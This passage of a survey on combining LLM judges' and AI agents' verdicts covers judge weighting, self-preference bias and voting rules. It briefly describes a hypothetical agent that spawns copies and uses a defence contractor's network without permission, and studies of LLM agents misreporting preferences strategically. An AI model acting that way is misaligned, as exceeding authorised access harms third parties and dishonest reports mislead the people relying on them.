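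HJA's rankings were also usually the most stable when the researchers added noisy judges. With the most noise, HJA's stability score on Chatbot Arena was 0.82, compared with 0.46 for the sensitivity-only model and 0.21 for the pooled one, but on the in-house data the sensitivity-only model did slightly better than HJA (0.36 to 0.33).

The rankings changed much more when the researchers added a biased source, which favoured a fixed group of models and supplied about as many comparisons as all the other judges together. The rank correlation between HJA's rankings before and after this addition was 0.62 on UltraFeedback, 0.23 on MT-Bench and 0.17 on Chatbot Arena. The other methods did worse on all three, but even HJA preserved little of the original order on Chatbot Arena. On the in-house data, the correlation was about −0.33 for every method. Yu and colleagues accept that their method can't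 certify a ranking when judges share a severe bias, and they recommend it as a diagnostic tool.

GLM-4.5-Air followed the consensus unusually strongly in some ways and departed from it just as unusually in others. A rule that weighted judges only by their sensitivity to the consensus would give this judge a lot of influence, even though it probably needs a closer look.

### Borrowing a record from earlier tasks

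A developer who has used the same judges before may have labels from those tasks. *JudgeFolio* (Wang, 2026) combines those labels with a few from the new task and treats choosing judges like choosing investments. A judge's *return* on an item is 1 if it is right and 0 if not, minus the score expected from guessing. JudgeFolio picks the weights that give the highest *Sharpe ratio*, which is the weighted panel's average return divided by the standard deviation of that return. Judges that err together make the panel's return vary more, so they get less weight.

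A higher Sharpe ratio doesn't always mean more correct answers. For example, suppose three judges are each right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions. The errors of judges 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.8, and judge 3's errors are unrelated to theirs. The best weights are about 26% each for judges 1 and 2, and 47% for judge 3. These weights raise the Sharpe ratio from 0.81, its value with equal weights, to 0.84. But judges 1 and 2 can still outvote judge 3 when they agree, so none of the panel's verdicts change.

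Accuracies and correlations are hard to estimate from a few labels, so JudgeFolio starts with estimates from past tasks and relies on them less as new labels come in. It carries over only the part of each judge's past accuracy that the judge's agreement with the majority doesn't explain. A judge that was right more often than its agreement with the others would suggest, such as a lone expert, can therefore keep credit for that.

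Wang tested the method with 30 judges, using 197 past tasks to predict performance on 35 new ones. With 100 labelled items per task, JudgeFolio's weighted vote had an error rate 11.5% lower, in relative terms, than an equally weighted vote (for example, 17.7% instead of 20%). When Wang used the combined labels to rank models, the Kendall correlation with the true ranking rose from 0.310 to 0.639, meaning the share of model pairs in the wrong order fell from about 35% to 18%. So a modest drop in errors can greatly improve a ranking, perhaps because the errors it removes favoured particular models.

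The advantage over simpler weights was smaller. Wang compared two versions of the method with *one-coin* weighting, which describes each judge by a single accuracy, at 19 different numbers of labels. The typical improvement in the Sharpe ratio was positive at all 19 for both versions, but it was statistically significant at only five for the full version and at 17 for the simplified version. With 5 to 20 labels, the simplified version needed about 40% fewer labels to match one-coin weighting. With 200 or more, the full version performed better than the simplified one.

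These gains seem to contradict *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, where weighting by accuracy and Dawid–Skene never closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and a simulated independent one. Much of the conflict arises because that paper measures improvement as a share of this gap, while JudgeFolio measures it as a share of an equal vote's errors. On MNLI, the panel was wrong on 28% of items and the gap was 22 points, so closing 11% of the gap would remove 2.4 points of error, or 9% of the panel's mistakes. Across all four datasets, the same limit allows a reduction of 7% to 10%, which isn't far below JudgeFolio's 11.5%.

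Wang also had 30 judges to choose from instead of nine, and a long record of earlier tasks. JudgeFolio uses the correlations between judges, which accuracy weights and Dawid–Skene ignore. The one method in the nine-judge study that used these correlations removed about a fifth of the errors on RewardBench, but it did worse than a simple majority vote on another dataset.

### Strong models aren't always strong judges

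Without labels or past records, giving the most capable model the most weight can be risky, because even the best model may judge poorly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs of proposals that experienced researchers had compared. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and Baig and colleagues kept only labels that the researchers felt strongly about. They estimate that a human researcher would agree with the labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

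The log-odds rule gives a researcher with 77% accuracy about three times the weight of a model with 60%. Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026) and found that they scored near chance, with GPT-6.2 Astra below it. The test's 92 pairs leave a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so it would be rash to apply the rule literally and count Astra's preferences as evidence for the opposite. The same margin means that Fable 5's 60% is only just distinguishable from guessing.

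TASTE also measures agreement with experienced researchers' preferences, because nobody knows yet which proposals would have worked best. A model may score badly because it misses flaws that the researchers see, or because it values different things in research. In either case, its general ability is a poor guide to how much its vote should count when judging research proposals.

Older results on more ordinary tasks are similar. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 AI judges with people. The small Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.880 with human scores, slightly higher than GPT-4.5 (0.874) and Llama 3.1 405B (0.862). The differences are tiny, but the much larger Llama model did no better than the small one. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, likewise found that a high Elo rating doesn't predict how well a model rejects invalid answers.

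An agent's reliability depends on its instructions as well as its model. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* compared nine ways of reducing bias in five judges. With one of these methods, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the reference labels 71.0% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4, which cost about 15 times as much, agreed 69.5%. That 1.5-point gap is small compared with the 11.5 points Claude gained from the most helpful change to its setup. A reliability weight therefore applies to a model together with its prompt and other settings, and a developer who rewrites the prompt should check the weight again.

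### Choosing a judge with few labels

Checking takes human labels, which are often scarce. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (2025) describes a company that had as few as 25 labelled samples per model. Suppose a developer uses 25 labels to pick the best of ten judges, one of which is right 80% of the time and the other nine 75%. If the judges' errors are independent and ties are broken at random, the developer will pick the best judge only about 22% of the time, because at least one of the other nine is very likely to score as well or better by chance.

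Real validation studies can have the same problem. According to SnipVote's *LLM Judge Validation Under Sparse Overlap* (2026), an AI-written summary of a research paper, validation picked the wrong judge from a set of ten 65% of the time when people had labelled 5% of the items. It also led to the wrong decision about deploying a judge 25% of the time. The summary suggests labelling about a quarter of the items, and choosing informative ones rather than sampling at random.

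Choosing the wrong judge doesn't always do much harm. In the example with ten judges, it lowers accuracy by only five percentage points, and a developer who averages several good judges doesn't have to choose one. The risk is greater when a judge gets a large weight because of a lucky score, which is a good reason to start from equal weights or past records and adjust the weights slowly.

Deciding whether one judge is good enough takes fewer labels than finding the best of ten that are nearly equal. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human annotator, which needs only a modest number of labelled examples.

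Labels can also be used to correct a judge rather than to choose one. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) treats human ratings as the real target and the judge's ratings as a cheap way to fill in the missing ones. It criticises the usual practice of validating a judge against human ratings and then discarding them. Suppose a judge gives a model's 1,000 answers an average of 7.2, and people rate a random 100 of them half a point lower on average than the judge does. The simplest version of the method subtracts that half point, giving a corrected average of 6.7. Repeating this for every model removes any favouritism by the judge from the ranking, apart from sampling error.

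AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* similarly used labelled datasets to estimate and correct each judge's bias. With five such datasets, the largest error in its estimates of models' quality was 1.2%, half that of the best method for combining 14 judges' votes. Voting presumably did worse because many of the judges were biased in the same direction.

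## Which agents should have a say

An agent's reliability weight depends on how well it judges, but whether it should have a vote at all is a separate question. People may vote in elections even if they are poor judges of policy, while a developer who drops a very accurate AI code reviewer from a panel probably doesn't wrong anyone.

### A hundred copies before a vote

Suppose the members of a housing association let AI agents vote for them on whether to build a playground or a car park. Ten agents each represent one member. Six favour the car park and four favour the playground. Just before the vote, an eleventh member, who wants the playground, starts 100 copies of one agent.

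The result depends on what gets a vote. Suppose the six car-park supporters each run their own agent on a Claude model, a company runs the four playground supporters' agents on GPT models, and the 100 copies run on Gemini. If several agents share a vote, the majority among them decides how to cast it.

| What gets one vote | Playground | Car park |
|---|---|---|
| Each running instance | 104 | 6 |
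| Each configuration | 5 | 6 |
| Each model family | 2 | 1 |
| Each operator | 2 | 6 |
| Each person represented | 5 | 6 |

If each running instance gets a vote, the eleventh member can win by paying to run 100 copies of an agent, and the car-park supporters would rightly object. If each configuration gets one vote instead, the copies share a vote and the car park wins, but the eleventh member can get the 100 votes back by changing a few words in each copy's prompt. Clone-robust weighting, which gives less weight to agents that closely resemble each other, would limit this, but similarity alone isn't enough to tell whether two agents represent one person or two.

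Giving each model family one vote is unfair to the six car-park supporters, who lose because they happened to choose the same supplier. If each operator gets one vote instead, the company's four clients have to share one, which is unfair to them. The eleventh member would also have a reason to set up more companies.

Counting the people represented seems best here, because the vote is about what the members want. The eleventh member gets the same vote as everyone else, so has little reason to complain. Members without an agent could still object that nobody asked them. If each of the 100 copies instead spoke for a different member who wanted a playground, 104 to 6 would be the right result. So the number of votes identical agents deserve may depend on how many people they represent.

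### Telling agents apart

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives an example of how hard it can be to tell where one agent ends and another begins. A user lets a Claude agent improve a home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on GPT and sends small Qwen agents to probe nearby networks. The FBI calls three months later because some part of this group has used a defence contractor's network without permission. The Claudes could count as one agent because they began as identical copies, or as eighteen because each has its own task and memory. The Qwen agents could count as separate agents or as tools of the others.

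Arbel and colleagues think legal liability requires two kinds of identity. *Thin identity* links each AI action to a human who answers for it. *Thick identity* picks out lasting AI units with coherent goals, so that a penalty reaches the unit that misbehaved. A model, instance or conversation thread isn't reliably such a unit, because copies may share one goal or pursue conflicting ones.

Arbel and colleagues propose the *A-corp*, a company that humans own and AIs run. An AI can act for the company only if it has the company's digital certificate. The AIs in charge have a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, because others might waste the company's money and computing power. Badly run A-corps would go broke, and Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with stable goals. This might work for liability, since an A-corp has assets to lose.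 It wouldn't work for voting without further limits, because if each A-corp came with a vote, anyone could get more votes by founding more A-corps.

Counting accounts has the same weakness. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent on a blockchain by its account, keys, declared abilities, level of autonomy and underlying model, which may be hidden. A hundred copies of one agent with separate accounts would count as a hundred agents, and outsiders might not be able to tell that they share a model. The housing association only needs to check which member each agent speaks for.

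### Representatives, instruments and agents with preferences of their own

The association's agents are representatives. A representative has a claim to be counted because the decision affects the person it represents, however accurate the agent is. But it may misrepresent that person, just as the Llama model that was given a woman's profile to judge a Reddit comment misrepresented some of the real women who had rated the comment. An agent that a member instructs and can overrule has a good claim to that member's vote, but a persona that a developer invented to sound like a member has a much weaker one, because it represents no real person who could object to its mistakes.

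An agent that checks proofs for errors is a tool. It has no claim to a vote of its own, so it belongs on the panel only if it makes the result more accurate. There is no special reason to give such agents equal votes, and the developer is free to weight them, drop them or run one of them fifty times. The people who rely on the result may still object if the developer chooses the agents badly.

Whether an agent's own preferences should ever count is much more controversial. The case for counting them is that some AI systems may come to have *moral status*, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) think it is not obvious whether present or near-term AIs are conscious to some degree. Even if an agent has moral status, it doesn't follow that it should vote. Children have moral status, and adults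 protect their interests without letting them vote.

Having preferences may not be enough to qualify an agent for a say. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that methods which count every agent's preferences equally could give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind. Counting a model's preferences may also amount to giving its developer extra votes, because developers shape what their models prefer.

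It is also unclear what a model's preferences are. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the preferences models express in tasks designed to reveal them with those that best explain their choices in strategic games. The models put more weight on their partner's payoff and on the environment in the dedicated tasks than in the games. Their estimated concern for the partner's payoff was close to zero in every game. The result of a vote on how to share something could therefore depend on whether it used the preferences expressed in dedicated tasks or those inferred from the models' choices in games.

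### Votes for minds that can be copied

If digital minds do deserve votes, the 100 copies become a harder problem. Shulman and Bostrom note that under ordinary democratic principles, digital minds would gain political control once they greatly outnumbered humans. They suggest that if humans could make exact duplicates of themselves, countries would probably change their constitutions so that elections didn't depend on who could afford the most "voting-clones". For example, people who copied themselves might have to share their vote with the copies.

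In the housing association, the copies would then have a hundredth of a vote each, and the car park would win by 6 to 5. Sharing also works if the copies later disagree. If 40 of them changed their minds, the car park would win by 6.4 to 4.6. Sharing also removes the incentive to make copies for an election, because nobody gains votes by making them.

A hundred copies of an agent might object to sharing one vote. If each copy is a separate person, a hundredth of a vote is unfair to someone who didn't choose to be a copy. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. They also suggest the principle that two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status however they came into existence, which seems to count against giving each copy less than a full vote.

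In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman answer that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment. A society might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, because otherwise people would have a reason to make them. They argue that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Regulation would let every mind that exists keep a full vote, but it would be hard to enforce if starting a copy were as easy as it is with today's agents.

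### Judges that favour their own answers

An agent may also have a stake in the result, most obviously when it judges its own work. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 requests, then asked each model to compare its answers with other models' answers of similar quality, showing it each pair in both orders.

LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in both presentation orders for 74.1% of pairs. When neither answer was its own, it picked a given one in both orders for 43.4% of pairs, so its self-preference was 31 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers, at 23 points (19.3% compared with 42.2%). Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no significant bias. One of those three, Llama 3.2 3B, can hardly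 count as impartial, because it picked its own answer in both orders only 0.7% of the time and picked other models' answers just as rarely.

The rival explanation is that the preferred answers are better. Yang and colleagues tried to rule this out by using only pairs that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. But Claude may rate its own answers lower because it detects faults that GPT-5 and Gemini don't. On a deliberately difficult sample, three human experts agreed with the automatic sorting into equal and unequal pairs 79.8% of the time, so some of the "equal" pairs probably weren't equal.

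Yang and colleagues also intend the comparison with other models' answers to remove general preferences for style and length, but it doesn't seem to do so fully. A judge that prefers short answers and writes them itself would tend to pick its own even if it didn't know who wrote them. Having the judges choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then taking the majority, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

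A judge may also pick its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tests this by taking cases where the judge's answer was worse than its rival's and replacing the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If the judge favors the replacement just as much, authorship isn't the reason. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this check.

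Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers to maths problems an average probability of 33% of being the better answer, about 5 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. Some larger models did show a real bias towards their own answers. On the MMLU exam questions, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers 62%, 19 points more than it gave other models'. That result rests on only 50 questions, and most of the models in the study are now old.

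The two studies may be compatible, because Roytburg and colleagues looked at answers that were worse than their rivals, where confusion can explain a lot, and Yang and colleagues looked at close pairs, where the judge's taste can decide the winner. For a leaderboard, it may not matter much whether a judge recognises its own answers or shares their style, because the judge's model gains either way.

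There is less evidence about whole model families. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a 10–25% preference for outputs from the judge's own model family in a table of documented biases. The range is secondhand and doesn't show how much of the preference remains after accounting for output quality.

### When models rank one another

In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six models answered the same questions, and each then ranked all six answers without being told which model wrote which. Three of the models were versions of GPT-4o, and the others were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus. Gao and colleagues combined the rankings for each question with Kemeny's rule and compared the results with people's rankings from Chatbot Arena.

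The combined rankings were closer to people's than any single model's. On one set of general questions, the average correlation with people's rankings was 0.37 for Kemeny's rule and 0.31 for the best single model. These figures are low because each ranking covers only one question. When the researchers averaged the rankings over a whole set of maths problems, only one of the 15 pairs of models was in the opposite order to people's. The averaged rankings usually matched people's better than rankings by accuracy did, but on MMLU the accuracy ranking was closer by Kendall's τ (0.89 to 0.73).

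Most models placed themselves higher than the other models placed them. Claude 3 Opus gave itself an average position of 3.2 on the general questions, while the others gave it 4.1. But on a set of maths questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet placed itself lower than the others placed it, at 3.2 compared with their 2.6.

Gao and colleagues then removed the position that each model gave itself and combined the rest. In the three sets of questions that they report in most detail, this changed the order only for the maths questions. With self-votes, the newest GPT-4o came first with an average position of 2.25, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 2.37. Without them, Sonnet came first with 2.33, ahead of GPT-4o with 2.51.

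Excluding self-votes isn't enough if models also favour other models from their own family. Each GPT-4o version still had two other GPT-4o versions among its five remaining judges. Excluding same-family judges as well would leave no judge to compare a GPT model with a Claude model, because every judge belongs to one of those two families. Adding judges from other developers would solve this. Even without a self-vote, a model can help itself by ranking its closest rival last.

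### Voting strategically

Putting a rival last is a case of *strategic voting*, submitting a false ranking to get a preferred result. In the earlier five-agent example, Borda's rule puts B one point ahead of A. If one of the three agents that rank the plans A, B, C submits A, C, B instead, B loses a point and ties with A. If the rule breaks ties alphabetically, the agent's favourite, A, then wins.

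Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that this problem is almost unavoidable. Let $f$ be a rule that picks exactly one winner from the agents' rankings without using chance, and suppose that at least three items can win. Unless one agent is a dictator, there is some profile in which an agent $i$ with the true ranking $R_i$ can submit a false ranking $R_i'$ such that

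$$f(R_i', R_{-i}) \succ_i f(R_i, R_{-i}),$$

where $R_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' rankings and $\succ_i$ means that agent $i$ prefers the first winner to the second.

The theorem assumes that agents may have any ranking. If they instead care only about the length of a draft, for example, a developer can ask each agent for its ideal length and choose the median. An agent that wants a draft shorter than the median can't lower the median by asking for an even shorter one, and asking for a longer one can only make the result worse for that agent.

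The theorem doesn't show how often lying can help a voter, or whether a language model would notice the opportunity. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, designed a test of this with 600 small elections under five voting rules. The model gets a ranking to treat as its true preferences, the four other ballots and the voting rule. Lying can help in exactly half of the elections, and a program tries all possible ballots to find every lie that would help. Depending on the prompt, the model is told to vote sincerely, to get the best result for itself, to remember that honesty matters or to act as an expert in voting theory.

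The paper gives baselines for comparison but no results from language models, so it doesn't answer the question in its title. In the elections where lying can help, an honest voter never gains from a lie, a perfect strategist always does, and a voter who picks a ballot at random does so 22% of the time. A model that gains from a false ballot in a fifth of these elections may therefore be making mistakes rather than voting strategically. The random voter's success rate ranges from 13% under Borda's rule to 30% under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes.

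*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tests language models on a related task, in which a procedure assigns agents to places according to the preferences they report. The agents sometimes misreported their preferences under two procedures that can reward this. Misreporting often got them a better place under the Boston mechanism, which gives priority to agents that list a place first, but often got them a worse one under a more complicated procedure called EADA.

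An agent that lies about its preferences can distort the ranking even if the lie doesn't help it. A developer can make strategic voting harder by hiding the other ballots until all the agents have voted. Choosing judges with no stake in the result also helps, since an agent that doesn't care who wins has no strategic reason to lie.

### Who picks the panel

Whoever chooses which agents vote can determine the result. Suppose the housing association lets only three of the original ten agents decide. Most of the ten favour the car park, but 40 of the 120 possible panels of three have a majority for the playground. Anyone who knows the agents' views can pick one of those 40. Even a fair draw would produce one a third of the time, so a small panel may go against the majority of the ten even when nobody is cheating.

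Researchers also choose which agents have a say, usually for innocent reasons. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 and Gemini to decide which answers were equally good. With two other judges, different pairs of answers would have counted as equal, and perhaps different models would have been listed as biased.

Choosing the panel before seeing the items makes it harder to pick judges for the verdicts they are likely to give. It also helps to publish the reasons for including each judge and to check whether a different panel changes the result. A developer can justify the choice of agents used as instruments by the agents' record on questions with known answers. When agents represent people, the people affected have a better claim than the developer to decide who speaks for them. But someone must first decide who is affected, and putting that to a vote requires deciding who may vote.

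Whoever chooses which AI agents vote can often also set their preferences. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would be objectionable to engineer the preferences of new digital minds so that they consent to whatever arrangement their creators want. A developer who writes the instructions for every agent already has a limited form of this power, and can keep rewording them until the developer's preferred plan wins. The developer then determines the result, even if all the agents vote sincerely under a good voting rule.

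## What a single ranking leaves out

Even if the right agents vote sincerely, a combined ranking keeps only a small part of what they submitted. Six items have 720 possible orders, so one order carries $\log_2 720 \approx 9.5$ bits, about as much as nine or ten yes-or-no answers. Ten agents' orders carry up to 95 bits, but less if the agents tend to agree, because each ranking then helps predict the others. If every combination of ten rankings is possible, an average of about 5 × 10²⁵ combinations lead to each combined order, so nobody can work out the original rankings from the result.

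Lost information matters only if it would change what somebody does, and much of what is lost here would not. Some of the 95 bits only record which agent submitted which ranking, and ignoring that leaves about 73. A developer who merges rankings to cancel random errors also doesn't need a record of those errors.

### Two populations with the same ranking

Many aggregation rules start by reducing the agents' rankings to *pairwise tallies*, which count how many agents prefer each item to each other item. *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz, 2024) notes that Borda's, Copeland's and Kemeny's rules need only these tallies. With ten agents and six items, there are 15 pairs with 11 possible counts each, so the tallies hold at most 52 bits, fewer than the full rankings can require. Different sets of rankings must therefore produce the same tallies,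 and some of those sets differ in ways that matter.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two populations of users and six language models, here called A to F. One population splits into two groups that rank the models in opposite orders, and the other is a mixture of ten equal groups.

| Population | Share | Order from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
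| Split | 60% | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| Split | 40% | F, E, D, C, B, A |
| Mixed, group 1 | 10% | A, B, C, F, D, E |
| Mixed, group 2 | 10% | C, B, D, F, E, A |
| Mixed, group 3 | 10% | C, D, A, F, B, E |
| Mixed, group 4 | 10% | A, E, B, F, D, C |
| Mixed, group 5 | 10% | B, E, D, F, A, C |
| Mixed, group 6 | 10% | A, D, E, F, C, B |
| Mixed, group 7 | 10% | A, D, E, F, B, C |
| Mixed, group 8 | 10% | B, C, E, F, A, D |
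| Mixed, group 9 | 10% | B, C, E, F, D, A |
| Mixed, group 10 | 10% | A, C, D, F, E, B |

For each of the 15 pairs of models, 60% of each population prefer the one with the earlier letter. In the mixed population, for example, groups 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 10 prefer A to B, and groups 4 to 9 prefer E to F. The Bradley–Terry model therefore gives the ranking A, B, C, D, E, F for both populations, as does every other rule that follows these majorities.

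Now suppose that each user tries the top three models and keeps the best one. In the mixed population, half the users like A best, 30% like B best and 20% like C best, so everyone finds their favourite. In the split population, 40% of users see only the three models they like least. Putting F on the shortlist instead of C would give everyone in the split population their favourite. In the mixed population, it would take C away from the users who like it best and help nobody, because everyone there ranks F fourth. A developer with only the tallies can't tell which shortlist is better. (To detect shortlists that shut out a large group, Haghtalab and colleagues borrow a test called *local stability* from earlier research on electing committees.)

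The tallies don't show which item most agents rank first. If one agent ranks three plans A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, every pair is tied. The same is true if the rankings are B, A, C and C, A, B. But B is nobody's favourite in the first case, and A is nobody's favourite in the second. Halpern and colleagues prove that larger comparisons don't solve the problem. A developer could know how the whole population ranks every set that omits just one item and still not know the most common favourite.

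However, a developer estimating a correct order under Condorcet's model of errors needs only the tallies, because they determine the profile's total Kendall distance from every order. Under this model, the two populations would be equally good evidence for the order A to F. But independent errors would almost never produce two exactly opposite orders with nothing in between, so the split population's profile would show that the model is wrong. A developer who keeps only the tallies can't check for this, even though the tallies are sufficient only if the model is right.

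### Close votes and lopsided votes

A ranking that puts A above B could come from ten agents who all prefer A, or from six who prefer A and four who prefer B. Removing three of A's votes would put B ahead in the split case, but no removal could in the unanimous one. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calls a leaderboard *top-k robust* at a given level if no removal of that share of the votes can change which models are in the top $k$.

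The places on a leaderboard also hide the sizes of the gaps. On the people's full DSArena leaderboard, Sun and colleagues give Claude Opus 5 a rating of 1,858, GPT-5.6 Sol 1,725 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1,640. If these ratings use the usual Elo scale, Opus should beat Sol 68% of the time, and Sol should beat Flash 62% of the time. The list "Opus, Sol, Flash" would look the same if all three were nearly level. (These gaps reflect how often users choose each model, which isn't the same as how strongly they prefer it.)

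Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, measured the disagreement hidden by the ranking on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They used about 89,000 votes with a clear winner, covering 52 models. By their count, 72% of these votes cancel out because another user voted the opposite way on the same pair. They conclude that the leaderboard conceals groups with conflicting preferences.

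The 72% is weaker evidence for this than it seems. If users split 64 to 36 on a pair, 72% of the votes on that pair cancel out. Two groups with different tastes can produce such a split, but so can users with the same taste who find the two models about equally good. Moondra and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations because their data don't identify the voters.

A full order can also rank items that nobody compared. In the Italian creative-writing votes, one of the Llama 4 models beat a GPT-4.1 model, and o3 beat an experimental Nova model, but no vote compared a model from one pair with a model from the other. The Bradley–Terry fit still put all four models in order, with the Llama model first and o3 second. Readers of the published order can't tell that guess from a result based on thousands of votes.

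### Deleting a cycle

When majorities form a cycle, a rule has to override at least one of them to produce a ranking without ties. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, treat this as cleaning up noise. GPT-4o compared ten answers to each of a set of programming and maths problems. Its preferences contained at least one cycle for 64% of the programming problems and 38% of the maths problems. (Ten answers make 120 sets of three, so a cycle can appear even when nearly all the comparisons are consistent.)

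Their method works in three steps:

1. Add up how often the judges prefer each answer to each other answer.
2. Delete the comparisons with the smallest total weight that leaves no cycle.
3. Rank each answer by how many others it beats, directly or through a chain of the remaining comparisons.

An exact search for the smallest deletion gives Kemeny's order, because the deleted weight equals the total Kendall distance. The researchers use a faster approximation instead.

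In the earlier seven-agent example, the method drops the narrow majority for A over B and returns B, C, A. It would return the same ranking if all seven agents had submitted B, C, A, so a reader who sees only the result can't tell that four of the seven agents in the example prefer A to B.

Losing the deleted comparisons is reasonable if the cycle comes from mistakes. Hu and colleagues prove that if a true order exists and each judge independently reverses each comparison with a probability below one half, the method almost always recovers the true order when there are enough judges. In practice, the deletion raised the average score of answers picked by three small judges across five benchmarks from 54.9 to 57.0.

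The proof doesn't apply if the agents have different values. If 300 agents form three equal blocs with the rankings in Condorcet's example, any ranking without ties has to override a two-to-one majority, and a tie-break decides which one. Adding more agents to each bloc makes the cycle more certain.

Cycles don't seem to be a large problem on Arena. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million votes and found that statistical models that allow cycles predict unseen votes hardly any better than those that don't. But users can disagree even when there are no cycles. The split population in the earlier example has none, and its two groups disagree about every pair.

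### One ranking for different tasks

Suppose model X beats model Y in 80% of comparisons on coding, and Y beats X in 70% of comparisons on letter writing. If half of the comparisons are about coding and half about letter writing, X wins 55% overall and ranks first. If only a quarter are about coding, X wins 42.5% and Y ranks first, although neither model has changed. Someone who only writes letters should use Y in both cases, but the overall ranking puts Y first only when enough of the comparisons are about letter writing.

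Moondra and colleagues report large differences of this kind between languages. They fitted a separate ranking to the votes from each language family. In these rankings, the top five models overall moved from their overall positions by an average of 5 to 14 places, depending on the model. Grok 4 was in the overall top five but came last of 52 for the Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew.

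Small samples probably explain some of these differences. The researchers accepted any group with at least 50 votes, which is fewer than one vote per model. They also tested each group's ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it. With 52 scores to adjust, a ranking can fit 50 votes closely even if the voters chose at random. Testing the rankings on new votes from the same groups would show how much of the difference is real.

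### The reasons behind a verdict

A ranking records which plan an agent prefers and not why. Suppose three agents decide whether to run a plan, and each will approve it only if it is both correct and safe:

| | Correct? | Safe? | Run the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | no | no |
| Agent 2 | no | yes | no |
| Agent 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A majority of agents can judge that a plan is correct, and a majority can judge that it is safe, yet a majority can still vote against running it, even though each agent is consistent. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the *discursive dilemma*. Their example is a court in which three judges decide whether a valid contract existed, whether the defendant broke it, and so whether the defendant is liable.

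The court finds the defendant not liable if it votes on the conclusion, but liable if it votes on each premise and derives the conclusion from those votes. List and Pettit prove that the same problem affects every procedure that shares certain features with majority voting, such as treating all members alike and all propositions alike.

When a verdict depends on three premises, even a unanimous verdict can conflict with the majority view on each premise. Suppose three agents will accept a plan only if it is correct, safe and affordable, and each agent objects on a different one of these grounds. All three reject the plan, although two of them think it is correct, two think it is safe and two think it is affordable.

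Which procedure works better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Suppose three agents judge correctness and safety separately, and each is right 70% of the time on each question, with independent errors. If the plan is correct and safe, voting on the premises approves it 61% of the time and voting on the conclusion 49% of the time. If it is correct but unsafe, voting on the premises wrongly approves it 17% of the time and voting on the conclusion 11% of the time. A developer who worries mainly about unsafe plans might therefore prefer to vote on the conclusion.

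Suppose the agents instead rank the plan against doing nothing. The developer sees that two of them prefer doing nothing, but not that agent 1 found a danger and agent 2 found a bug. A developer who knew these reasons could check them, and might fix the plan or find that both agents were wrong. Otherwise, the obvious step is to give up on the plan or ask for a new one, which may have the same fault.

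### How far individual users differ from the leaderboard

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, tried to measure how much a leaderboard leaves out about each user. They used public Chatbot Arena votes on 20 models, keeping only the 115 of 13,383 users who had voted at least 25 times. These users asked an average of 59 different questions each. The researchers ranked the models separately from each user's votes, once with the Bradley–Terry model and once with Elo. They calculated Spearman's correlation between each user's ranking and the overall one, using only models the user had judged.

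The average correlation was 0.04 for Bradley–Terry and 0.43 for Elo. Under Bradley–Terry, 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. By that measure, the overall leaderboard is almost no help in predicting which models a typical user will like. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

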